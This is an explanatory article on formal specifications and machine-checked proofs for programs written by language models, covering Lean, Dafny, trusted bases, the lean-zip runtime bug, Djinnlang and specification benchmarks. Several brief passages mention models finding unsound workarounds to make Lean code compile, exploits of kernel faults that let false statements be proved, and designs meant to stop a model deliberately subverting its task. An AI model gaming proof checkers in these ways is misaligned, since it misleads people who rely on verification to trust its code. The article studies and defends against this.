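# Formal specifications for programs written by language models: writing, reuse and review

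## What a formal specification is and what a proof leaves to trust

A formal specification states what a program must do, in a logical language precise enough for a machine to check a proof about it. The implementation is the program that a computer runs. Formal verification means proving that the implementation meets the specification. Such a proof covers every input that the specification allows, not only the inputs that somebody tested.

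Formal verification is decades old, but for most of that time few could afford it. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, and verifying the CompCert C compiler took about three. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof system Lean, recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving software free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it, so only critical fields such as cryptography paid for it.

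Language models have changed how much work a proof takes. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a compiler researcher describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a correctness proof for one stage of a compiler in about four days, where a comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. This is one person's experience, and the model had an existing proof of a related stage to imitate. Still, if a model can deliver a program together with its proof, people may be able to stop reading the program, though they would have to check that the specification matches what they wanted.

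### A specification for a very small program

Take a function that receives two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns the larger one. Call the result *r*. A specification for such a function usually has two halves. The precondition is what must hold of the input before the program runs, and the postcondition is what must then hold of input and output together. Any two numbers will do here, so there is no precondition to write. The postcondition is:

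*r* ≥ *a*, and *r* ≥ *b*, and (*r* = *a* or *r* = *b*).

Each clause is a predicate, a statement about given values that is either true or false. A program that always returns *a* is wrong. On inputs 2 and 5 it returns 2, which makes the clause *r* ≥ *b* false, so no valid proof can show that the program meets the postcondition. A program that returns *a* + *b* is also wrong. On the same inputs it returns 7, which is at least as large as both, so only the last clause rules it out. Without that clause, the specification would usually be called weak, meaning that some wrong programs also satisfy it.

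In Lean, the implementation, the specification and the proof can stand in one file:

```lean
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem larger_correct (a b : Nat) :
    larger a b ≥ a ∧ larger a b ≥ b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The definition of `larger` is the implementation. The specification runs from the word `theorem` to the sign `:=`, and the last two lines are the proof. They split the problem by whether *a* ≤ *b* and prove each case with a procedure for simple arithmetic. The specification doesn't prescribe a method, so a program that computed (*a* + *b* + |*a* − *b*|)/2 would also meet it.

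Larger programs can have specifications of the same form. Early in 2026 a group of AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean and proved it correct. One of its main theorems, reproduced in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, is that compressing and then decompressing any array of bytes smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original array. The size limit is a precondition, so the theorem guarantees nothing about larger arrays. Slides from Lean (2026), dated June, show a later version of the theorem that replaces the fixed limit with a maximum size set by the caller.

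### Proof assistants and automatic verifiers

A proof assistant is software that checks the definitions, statements and proofs that people or models write in it. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best known. In an interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura describes using Lean as writing code, stating properties of the code and proving them.

The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, checks each proof and accepts or rejects it. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, the notes of a lecture at MIT, that every statement in Lean is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. The kernel checks a proof by checking that the term has that type. Commands such as `split` and `omega` above, which Lean calls tactics, are programs that search for a suitable term. If a tactic has a bug and builds a bad term, the kernel rejects the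 term. Freer and Subramanian compare the term to a certificate in cryptography. The search for it may be long and unreliable, but a small program can check it mechanically. Lean's reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++.

Automatic program verifiers include Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, which verifies Rust programs; and SPARK, which verifies programs in a subset of Ada. The programmer writes preconditions and postconditions into the code as annotations. From the annotated code, the tool computes logical formulas called verification conditions. If all of them are true, the code meets its annotations. The tool passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make a formula false.

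For the function above, the branch where *a* ≤ *b* returns *b*, which gives the condition that if *a* ≤ *b*, then *b* ≥ *a*, and *b* ≥ *b*, and (*b* = *a* or *b* = *b*). This is true for all values, and the solver proves it without help. The wrong program that always returns *a* gives a condition that requires *a* ≥ *b*, with no assumption that implies it. The solver can refute that condition with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.

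When an automatic verifier's solver can prove the conditions it is given, nobody has to write a proof. But solvers handle only restricted classes of problems well. On a harder program, the solver may run out of time on a true condition, and the programmer then has to supply hints. Proof assistants can express far more but require an explicit proof, and language models have begun to take over the work of writing it. Users of an automatic verifier usually have to trust the solver and the program that generates the conditions, which together are much larger than a proof assistant's kernel.

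### Top-level specification and internal annotations

An annotated program contains many logical statements, and most of them need no human judgement. Suppose a program finds the largest element of a list by going through the list and keeping the largest element so far in a variable *m*. Its precondition is that the list is not empty. Its postcondition is that the result occurs in the list and is at least as large as every element.

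A verifier cannot follow the loop through an unknown number of iterations, so it needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after each iteration. Here the invariant is that *m* occurs among the elements already visited and is at least as large as each of them. The verifier checks that the invariant holds after the first element, that each further iteration preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition once no elements remain.

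The precondition and postcondition of the whole program form the top-level specification, which expresses what users want. The invariant is an internal annotation that only helps the proof. If an agent writes an invariant that is false or too weak to prove the postcondition, a check fails and the tool rejects the program. If every check succeeds, the postcondition holds even if the invariant is clumsy. The same is true of auxiliary lemmas in a Lean proof.

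There are two exceptions. The first is any annotation that tells the tool to accept a claim without proof, such as `assume` in Dafny or `sorry` in Lean. The second is any definition that the top-level specification uses, which is part of the specification wherever it appears in the file. If the agent had defined "occurs in the list" wrongly, the postcondition would have meant something different, and the proof would still have succeeded.

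Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard has proposed four questions for any claim that Lean has verified a result: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Tools can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first needs a person who knows what the statement was supposed to mean.

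### The trusted base

Everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean makes up the trusted base. For Lean, Mario Carneiro has drawn up an itemised list, which the online guide *Trust* reproduces. Extended to automatic verifiers, and with the specification and the unverified code included, it looks like this:

| Part | What one assumes | Matters for |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The statement and every definition it uses match what people wanted | Any proof |
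| Logic and axioms | No contradiction follows from them | Any proof |
| Kernel, or solver and condition generator | It accepts only valid proofs | Any proof |
| Translation into the tool's core language | The tool reads the program and the statement as a human reader would | Any proof |
| Compiler and runtime | The compiled program behaves like the program in the proof | Running the program |
| Hardware and operating system | They carry out the compiled program faithfully | Both |
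| Unverified parts | The code around the proved part does not undo its guarantees | Running the program |

The table leaves out the agent's program and its proof because neither has to be trusted. The kernel checks the proof against this program and this statement, regardless of who wrote the proof or how ugly it is. If the program violates the statement, no valid proof exists for the kernel to accept.

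That holds only if the check runs where the agent can't tamper with it. Code in a Lean file can perform arbitrary actions on the computer that builds it, and Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. This matters even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. Freer and Subramanian note that models find workarounds that make Lean code compile, even when they are unsound.

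No comparable check exists for whether the specification matches what people intended, because the kernel has no access to their intentions. Freer and Subramanian call the danger of a mismatch specification risk and give an example from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. One lemma gives the derivative of *x* to the power *p* as *p* times *x* to the power *p* − 1, with no conditions. At *x* = 0 and *p* = 1/2 the derivative does not exist, but the formal equation still holds because Lean assigns the value 0 to a missing derivative and the right-hand side also equals 0. Lean similarly defines division by zero as zero, so a program specification that defines "average" as sum divided by length would implicitly require the answer 0 for an empty list.

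A dispute in mathematics shows that a correct proof can leave such matters open. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem with a proof that Lean accepted. Superinteressante reports that mathematicians were still debating whether the solution answered the original question. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen believes that the code does reflect a solution, but anyone who read only the paper read about a different proof from the one Lean accepted.

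Kernels are small but do have faults. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two that allowed a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one while working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a release note from Lean (2026). The other was more serious because, according to Lean's note on it (2026), it defeated even the strictest checking procedure the manual recommends. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, this fault came to light after Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that Ramana Kumar had published. The developers fixed it one hour after the formal report.

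The usual remedy is to run several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to recur in another written in a different programming language. This works well against accidents but less well against an attacker. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the July fault and an unrelated fault in a second checker. The Lean community used several checkers for the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The soundness of the logic is still an assumption, because no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency,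 as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931.

Running a verified program requires trusting its compiler. A proof can also depend on the compiler, since Lean lets proofs use the result of running compiled code, which is much faster than calculating inside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used this to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. For a one-byte slice at an enormous position in a string, Lean's logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem reveals the reliance on compiled code, which appears as an extra axiom. For ordinary software, the mismatch is more worrying than the false proof, because a compiled program that sliced a string this way would have done something other than what its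 proof described, and the proof's axiom list would have shown no sign of the problem.

The most direct evidence on where faults remain comes from lean-zip. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked the code with more than 105 million machine-generated inputs. The theorems and documentation had been removed to hide the fact that the code was verified. The agent found no memory faults in the application code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, where the function that reserves memory adds 24 to the size requested. If that size is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wraps round to a tiny number, and the program then writes far past the end of its buffer. A 156-byte ZIP file is enough to trigger this. The agent also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, for which nobody had proved any theorem.

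Both bugs lay outside the proofs, in the runtime and in an unverified part. The attacks found no bugs in the rest, but this is weak evidence that decompression returns the original data, because attacks of this kind mainly test for crashes and memory faults, which Lean's type system already makes rare.

### Where the human work goes

Shifting human attention from the program to the specification helps only if the specification is easier to get right. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, it is hardly easier, because the postcondition is longer than the program. In lean-zip, by contrast, a theorem of a few lines covers a whole library's compression and decompression code. Whether specifications are generally easier to write than programs, for people and for agents, therefore has to be measured.

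A program's specification might reuse shared definitions that others have already examined. Alpöge, for example, proved a statement that others had already written in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported this formal version of the Riemann hypothesis before any proof existed. A specification that reuses definitions would also adopt their conventions, including setting a derivative to zero where it does not exist. It is an open question how much reuse improves correctness and how much reading it saves.

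It is also unclear where specifications will stay hard to write, however good the agents become. The archive reader in lean-zip crashed because it trusted a size of several exabytes in a file header without checking it. A theorem could have ruled that out, but only if someone had thought to state it.

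## Writing correctness as a predicate, and when that is easier than writing the program

People who want specifications to replace programs often say that specifications are easier. This can mean that a specification is shorter than the program, quicker to write, more likely to be right, or easier to write than the proof. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and only some of them may hold for a given program.

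### Four claims about ease

The best-supported comparison is between writing a specification and writing a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing the specification "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand". His example is the seL4 microkernel, which in 2009 had 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof. Each line of code took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. But he compares the specification with a handwritten proof, not with the program, and he expects models to write the proofs within a few years. If they do, the fact that specifications are easier to write than handwritten proofs will be no reason to prefer writing specifications to writing programs.

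In his February 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura argues that AI produces code faster than people can check it, and that a specification defines "correct" independently of the model that wrote the code. Writing a specification forces engineers to think through what a system must do, which invariants it must maintain and what can go wrong. He concedes that this isn't always easy but considers it "easier than writing the optimized implementation". He also recommends a shortcut in which a person and a model write a simple, slow program that is obviously correct, then the model writes a fast version and proves the two equivalent. He thinks the hard part of the work moves from implementation to design.

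De Moura gives no measurements, and much of his argument depends on the word "optimized". In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, the verification researcher Adam Chlipala argues that much of the complexity of real code comes from clever data structures and algorithms that make it fast, which a specification can leave out. He therefore expects the difference in size between specification and program to be greatest in programs whose developers care most about speed.

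Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) report figures in *Djinnlang* that fit this expectation. In their language, also called Djinnlang, a programmer writes only specifications, and a model supplies the program and the proof in Dafny. They gave three specifications to two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and then asked each model for one round of optimisation. The table gives the number of lines in each specification and program, excluding proofs.

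| Task | Specification | Claude, first version | Claude, optimised | GPT-6 Astra, first version | GPT-6 Astra, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 303 | 448 | 76 | 197 |
| LZ77 compressor | 81 | 448 | 545 | 72 | 210 |
| Interpreter for a small language | 166 | 257 | 1,440 | 187 | 359 |

A specification stays the same length however fast the program has to be. The specification for Claude's optimised interpreter is about a ninth as long as the interpreter itself. GPT-6 Astra's first versions were barely longer than their specifications, and the first compressor was shorter than its specification. Those first versions had valid proofs but were hardly usable. The Sudoku solver did not finish the hard puzzles within 15 minutes, and the compressor crashed on all three test files.

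For larger or lower-level programs, the specification can be about as long as the program, or longer. The Djinnlang compiler, whose specification is also in Djinnlang, has 4,088 lines of specification, 4,715 of program and 31,823 of proof. The specification is nearly as long as the program partly because of deliberate repetition. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) used 50 verified C programs that average 44 lines of code and 91 lines of specification. VeriFast is a verifier for C, and its annotations also have to describe details such as which memory the program has allocated. Ten further programs that the researchers wrote themselves averaged 34 lines of code and 32 of specification.

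There is little evidence on how long specifications take to write. For *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts write and cross-check Rocq specifications for the 164 small Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark, which took several person-weeks. A competent programmer could probably have written the Python functions faster, though the researchers did not compare the two.

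A specification is not more likely to be right just because it is a specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) found that many machine-written specifications accepted by a verifier also allow wrong outputs. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that models that see a faulty program may write a specification that matches the fault.

### A predicate with three clauses

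The HumanEval problem `sort_third` shows what a specification writer has to get right. It asks for a program that sorts the entries at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leaves the rest where they are. In [5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2], those positions hold 5, 4 and 2, which sort to 2, 4 and 5, so the correct output is [2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5].

A Python program for this is very short:

```python
def sort_third(xs):
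    ys = list(xs)
    ys[::3] = sorted(ys[::3])
    return ys
```

Yang and colleagues specify it in Rocq with a predicate about the input and the output. It has three clauses:

- *Permutation*: the output contains the same entries as the input, each the same number of times.
- *Untouched positions*: at every position *i* that is not divisible by 3, output[*i*] = input[*i*].
- *Sorted thirds*: for any two positions *i* < *j* that are both divisible by 3, output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*].

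Together these clauses allow exactly one output for each input. In the example, the untouched positions must hold 6, 3, 8 and 9. Because the output is a permutation, 5, 4 and 2 have to fill the other places, and the last clause puts them in order. If the writer forgets any one of the clauses, wrong outputs pass:

| Forgotten clause | Wrong output that now passes | A program that produces it |
|---|---|---|
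| Permutation | [0, 6, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0] | Writes 0 at every third position |
| Untouched positions | [2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9] | Sorts the whole list |
| Sorted thirds | [5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2] | Returns the input unchanged |

The permutation clause is probably the easiest to forget, since few people who ask for a sorting program think to say that the output should contain only numbers from the input. The clause also fixes the length of the output. Without it, [0, 6, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0, 7, 7] would also pass, because the other two clauses don't restrict positions 7 and 8.

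The specification for this problem, a Rocq predicate, takes 14 lines, while the program, a Python function, takes four. Both rely on a library for their main idea. The function calls Python's `sorted`, and the predicate uses Rocq's definition of a permutation. Without these, the programmer would have to write a sorting algorithm, and the specifier would have to define what it means for two lists to have the same entries. The definition is easier to write than the algorithm, but it is still easy to get wrong.

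### Recognising an answer without finding it

A predicate can be easier to write than a program because it only has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The predicate for `sort_third` doesn't specify a sorting algorithm, a data structure, or the order in which the program visits the list. A programmer has to choose all three, or call a library in which someone else has chosen them.

Factoring is the clearest case. Given a whole number *n*, the program must return two numbers *p* and *q* such that:

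*p* · *q* = *n*, and *p* > 1, and *q* > 1.

For *n* = 8,051, the numbers 83 and 97 satisfy the predicate, as a single multiplication confirms, but finding them takes a search. A short program can try every possible divisor, but on a number with several hundred digits it would never finish. The RSA cryptosystem depends on nobody knowing a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer. The best known methods take considerable expertise to implement, but the predicate is the same for all of them.

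Even here, the specifier can make a mistake. If *n* is 7, no *p* and *q* satisfy the predicate, so no program can meet the specification for every *n*. The specification needs either a precondition that *n* is greater than 1 and not prime, or a clause that lets the program report that no such factors exist.

A specification can describe a program that nobody knows how to write. Surfing Complexity's *You can specify even when you can’t implement* (2024) gives a TLA+ specification of a program that settles the twin prime conjecture. The conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it.

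Factoring is easy to specify because it reverses multiplication, which everyone already understands. Other problems have the same form. *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* (Fuchs, 1992) discusses the integer square root *r* of a number *i*, which can be defined by *r*² ≤ *i* < (*r* + 1)². For *i* = 20 this gives 4, because 16 ≤ 20 < 25. Henniger and colleagues specify a function that reads a number from text as the reverse of the function that prints it, so the result must be the number that prints as the given text. This specification takes only a few lines but is stricter than most people would expect. The reading function has to reject "12" with a space in front, because the printing function doesn't write 12 that way. To accept spaces, Henniger and colleagues replace the printing function with a relation that connects each number to several possible texts.

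The factoring predicate also allows more than one answer. For *n* = 12, both 2 · 6 and 3 · 4 satisfy it. Chlipala considers this freedom useful. His example is the database language SQL, in which a query describes the wanted records and the engine may return them in any order unless the query specifies one. If every query fixed an order, the engine could not take advantage of a new data structure that stores records differently.

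Henniger and colleagues take the opposite default. In Djinnlang, the model must prove that any two outputs that satisfy the specification for the same input are equal. In symbols, if *P* is the precondition and *Q* relates inputs to outputs:

for all *x*, *o*₁, *o*₂: if *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*, *o*₁) and *Q*(*x*, *o*₂), then *o*₁ = *o*₂.

It must also prove that at least one output exists for every allowed input. The factoring predicate fails the uniqueness test until the writer adds, for instance, that *p* is the smallest divisor of *n* greater than 1. The authors want a model to have no influence over what a program computes, partly because they don't rule out a model deliberately subverting its task.

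Chlipala addresses the same danger by suggesting that a company imagine its biggest competitor writing any program that meets the specification. If the company would accept every such program, the freedom the specification leaves does no harm. This test is better when several answers are equally good, but it depends on someone imagining the bad programs. Djinnlang's proof of uniqueness doesn't depend on that, although it can't show that the single permitted answer is the right one.

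### Where the advantage disappears

Some problems offer no description of the answer that is simpler than a method for computing it. The Fibonacci numbers start with 0 and 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. A predicate that says "*r* is the *n*th Fibonacci number" has to define those numbers, and the usual definition is:

*F*(0) = 0, *F*(1) = 1, and *F*(*n*) = *F*(*n* − 1) + *F*(*n* − 2) for *n* ≥ 2.

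This definition, written in almost any programming language, is also the simplest program. Specifying it saves no work, and the specifier can make the same mistakes as the programmer, such as starting the sequence at the wrong number.

The specification can even have the same technical problems as the program. Yang and colleagues show a model's attempt to specify a related sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous four. The model wrote the recursion directly, and Rocq rejected it. Rocq accepts a recursive definition only if it can verify that the recursion ends, which it checks with a strict rule about the form of the arguments. The model's definition was mathematically sound but broke this rule, so the model would have had to rewrite the recursion, which is ordinary programming work.

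The recursive definition becomes useful again when the program has to be fast. Running it directly recalculates the same values many times, so *F*(50) takes about 41 billion calls, while a loop that stores the last two numbers needs about 50 additions. If an agent writes the loop, the definition is a good specification for it, as in de Moura's shortcut.

For a table of customs tariffs, writing the specification is no easier than writing the program. Suppose books carry a duty of 0%, shoes 8% and bicycles 14%, and the table has several hundred more rows. The specification and the program both have to list every category and its rate, because no shorter rule generates the table. If the specifier types 80 instead of 8 for shoes, an agent can write a program that charges 80% and prove that it meets the specification.

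Software engineers have argued about whether every precise specification ends up resembling code. Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) that a document precise enough to generate a working program reliably must become code or something very like it. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI project that developers can supposedly build by giving its written specification to a coding agent. The specification includes database fields, a formula for the delay between retries and whole procedures in pseudocode, and is a sixth as long as the accompanying program. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell from the specification, the result had several bugs and made no progress on a simple sample task.

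In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, rejects the general claim that a sufficiently comprehensive specification is code. He points out that a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs and code to just one of them, so the two differ if the set has more than one member. A specification is good enough when its writer would be satisfied with any reasonable program in the set.

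Wayne's distinction is conceptually right, but it doesn't determine how much work a specification saves. Many different programs implement the tariff table, so by his definition the table is not code, yet writing it as a specification is no easier than writing it as a program. Gonzalez's example is a prose document. It shows that business rules and configuration details need as much precision in a specification as in code, but it is not evidence about factoring or sorting, where a predicate can state what a correct result is without giving an algorithm.

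A specifier can catch some mistakes in rules like tariffs by adding statements that the table should satisfy, such as that every category appears in exactly one row and that no rate exceeds 20%. The limit on rates catches 80 typed for 8, but not 9 typed for 8. Henniger and colleagues recommend this kind of repetition. Their specification for printing a number computes each digit as a remainder after division by 10, and also requires each character to lie between "0" and "9". If the writer types 100 instead of 10, some remainders exceed 9, so no program can satisfy both statements, and the failed proof reveals the mistake.

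### A round trip that compresses nothing

Leaving out its size limit, the lean-zip theorem is an equation about a round trip:

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*.

This equation doesn't require a compression library to make data smaller. It holds for all data even if both functions return their input unchanged, which is the program Chlipala's imaginary competitor would deliver. Lean-zip does compress data, though the theorem doesn't require it to, and according to de Moura it passed zlib's existing tests.

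Reversing a known operation worked for factoring because multiplication already has a fixed meaning. In the round trip, the agent writes both functions, and the equation only requires decompression to undo compression. We can fix the meaning of decompression, for instance by requiring the published DEFLATE format that zlib uses. This rules out the simplest cheat, in which both functions return their input unchanged. But a program could still pass without compressing anything, because DEFLATE allows blocks of uncompressed data.

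No program can meet the added requirement that the compressed data always be shorter than the original. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so two different inputs would have the same compressed form, and decompression could not return both.

The LZ77 specification of Henniger and colleagues solves the problem. LZ77 replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so the compressed data is a series of tokens. The specification defines how to decode the tokens and the smallest number of tokens that can encode the data, and it requires the program to reach that minimum. It computes the minimum with a recurrence over the tokens that could come next at each position. The compression ratio is therefore part of the specification, and programs can differ only in speed.

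Requiring the compressor's output to be as short as possible made the proof much more expensive. Claude's first verified versions of the three test programs cost about $360 at list prices, and the compressor accounted for $236 of that, mostly because Claude had to prove this property. The requirement would also exclude many practical compressors, which produce somewhat larger files in order to run faster. A team that wants "usually much smaller, and fast" has no equally simple clause to write and may have to rely on tests for that part.

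### Why a predicate can be harder for an agent

Coding agents rely heavily on running the code they write. An agent runs its program, reads the error or the failed test, changes the program and tries again. If its first version of `sort_third` sorts the whole list, one example is enough to reveal the mistake.

A computer can evaluate the `sort_third` predicate for any given input and output because the predicate refers only to positions in a finite list. But many natural specifications quantify over infinitely many values. For example, the greatest common divisor of *i* and *j* is a number *d* that divides both, such that no larger whole number divides both. Checking the last condition literally would mean trying every number above *d*.

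Fuchs makes this specification executable by searching only up to *i*, since no divisor of a positive *i* is larger than *i*. Working out such a bound takes a little mathematics, which is a new opportunity for error. This bound is wrong if *i* can be 0. Every number divides 0, so the greatest common divisor of 0 and 6 is 6, but a search that stops at 0 never reaches 6.

Sometimes a computer can't directly check even a candidate answer. Fuchs discusses a specification of an approximate square root *s* of *x*, which requires that some real number *r* exist with *r*² = *x* and |*s* − *r*| < 0.01. A computer can't search through all the real numbers for *r*. As Fuchs gives it, the specification also accepts −2 as the square root of 4, because (−2)² = 4. An agent that could run the specification on a few values would have a good chance of noticing this.

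If an agent can't run a predicate, it can try to prove that the predicate holds for particular examples. Yang and colleagues test specifications this way, by having a model try to construct a Rocq proof that the specification accepts a correct input and output. A successful proof shows that the specification accepts the example. If the attempt fails, either the specification rejects the example or the model just didn't find the proof. Failed attempts are common. Even with specifications written by experts, the best model could prove all the examples for less than a third of the problems.

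Some of these failures are unrelated to the specification. In one case, a model wrote three pieces of proof, one for each part of a statement. Rocq had already proved two of the parts automatically, so it applied the first piece to the remaining part and reported an error. An agent that blamed the specification for this error might change it even though it was correct.

Trying to prove the finished program correct gives better feedback, but mostly about specifications that require too much or contradict themselves, because no program can meet them and the proof fails. Henniger and colleagues found four bugs in the draft specification of their compiler because the model could not prove something that turned out to be false. A missing clause gives the program less to satisfy and usually makes the proof easier, so the agent sees only success. Djinnlang's uniqueness requirement turns many missing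 clauses into failures. For instance, without the sorted-thirds clause, `sort_third` has several permitted outputs and the uniqueness proof can't succeed. But a wrong specification can still pass the uniqueness test, such as one that requires the output to equal the input.

When a model searches for a long time and finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the programmer can't tell whether the specification is impossible to satisfy, the proof is hard, or the model is too weak. Henniger and colleagues describe this as the worst outcome in their system, although it didn't occur with any of their four programs.

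### Choosing between three styles

A specification can be a relational predicate, an executable check or a simple reference program. The following table applies each to sorting a list of records by a key, such as customers by age.

| Style | Specification of sorting | What a writer can run | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational predicate | The output is a permutation of the input, and the keys never decrease | Often nothing | A missing clause goes unnoticed |
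| Executable check | A function counts each record in both lists, compares neighbouring keys and returns true or false | The check, on any given input and output | Bounds or shortcuts change the meaning |
| Reference program | Insertion sort, with the requirement that the fast program return the same list | The complete program, on any input | It fixes details that nobody asked for |

Computer scientists debated this choice long before language models. According to Fuchs, Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued in 1989 that specifications should not be executable. They thought that requiring a specification to run limits what its writer can express, tempts programmers to copy its algorithm and makes it harder to verify a program that works differently. They also considered a proof about a specification more powerful than running it on individual cases.

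A specification that requires the same output as a reference program can reject acceptable programs. For example, the records (2, b), (2, c) and (1, a) can be sorted by number as either [(1, a), (2, b), (2, c)] or [(1, a), (2, c), (2, b)]. Insertion sort normally returns the first. If the specification is "returns the same list as insertion sort", a quicksort that returns the second is wrong, even though the user may not care about the order of b and c.

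Fuchs replied that the worst problem in software was incorrectness, and that running a specification helps show early whether it matches what users want. He rewrote Hayes and Jones's examples in a logic language, where a specification can remain a relation and still run. His version of sorting tries permutations of the list until it finds one that is in order. It contains no real sorting algorithm and allows both outputs in the example above. It is also extremely slow, since a list of ten entries has 3,628,800 permutations. Fuchs defends the method only as a way to try out a specification.

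His example of the Hamming numbers shows how running a specification can reveal an omission. He describes them as the numbers whose only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. The full sequence is infinite, so he runs the specification with an upper limit of 20 and gets a list that begins 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8. The list omits 1, which mathematicians usually include and which the definition doesn't exclude, since 1 has no prime factors. A reader could easily miss the omission in the formula but is more likely to ask about it on seeing the list.

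Yang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on specifications that a model has to both write and prove things about. Rocq can execute recursive functions, written as `Fixpoint` definitions, but not relations defined by rules, written as `Inductive` definitions. The experts used `Fixpoint` in about 40% of their specifications. The three strongest models used it in 33.6% to 43.9% of theirs, and the weaker models rarely used it.

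The researchers then rewrote the experts' specifications without any `Fixpoint` definitions. The new versions were longer and harder to read, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover in the study, succeeded with markedly fewer of them. Rocq can often calculate the result of a recursive function for a test case, but with a relation the model has to build the proof rule by rule.

This result favours executable parts, but it comes from proofs about individual test cases, where calculation helps most. It doesn't show that executable specifications are better for proving a program correct on all inputs. They may also be a poor choice for testing models. The benchmark CLEVER requires non-executable specifications because a model could otherwise copy the specification and submit it as the program.

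Yang and colleagues point out that a single specification can contain both executable and non-executable parts, so a whole specification is not always clearly one or the other. For `sort_third`, an agent could give people the three relational clauses to read, write a function that checks them, run the function on examples and prove that it agrees with the clauses for every pair of lists. Any errors that the examples reveal would then be errors in the clauses too. For the square root over the real numbers, the agent would first have to find a condition that avoids the search for *r* and prove that it is equivalent to the original.

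## How well agents write specifications in tests

How well agents score at writing specifications depends heavily on the test method. In two sets of tests from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 35% to 98%.

### What the model starts from

An agent can write a specification from a description of what a program should do, which requires turning somebody's intention into logic. It can also write one from an existing program, but then it can simply state what the program does, including any faults. For the wrong program that always returns *a* instead of the larger number, it might write the postcondition *r* = *a*, which a verifier would accept.

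Annotations derived from code are poor evidence of whether agents can write down what people want, though they can be useful for other purposes, such as proving that a program never reads outside its memory. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) classifies SpecGen for Java and AutoSpec for C as tools that don't start from a description. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), the benchmark VeriBench starts from Python programs, which a model has to restate in Lean. *VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, has one task in which the model sees only a description and another in which it also sees the code.

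Of the three benchmarks discussed below, CLEVER and Verus-SpecBench give the model a description without a program. COINS adds a correct Python program, so a model that misreads the description can still get the specification right by following the code.

### Proving equivalence with a hidden specification

For *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote Lean specifications for 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems. A model reads a problem's description and writes its own specification without seeing the researchers' version. It must then prove that the two specifications are equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that it meets the researchers' specification. The problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts both proofs.

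Two specifications are equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other. Let *P*(*f*, *x*) mean that program *f* satisfies the model's specification on input *x*, and *Q*(*f*, *x*) that it satisfies the reference. The model has to prove:

for every *f*: (for all *x*, *P*(*f*, *x*)) if and only if (for all *x*, *Q*(*f*, *x*)).

Unlike a set of tests, such a proof can't miss a rare case. But the score is only as reliable as the reference, and a model may write a correct specification and then fail to find the proof.

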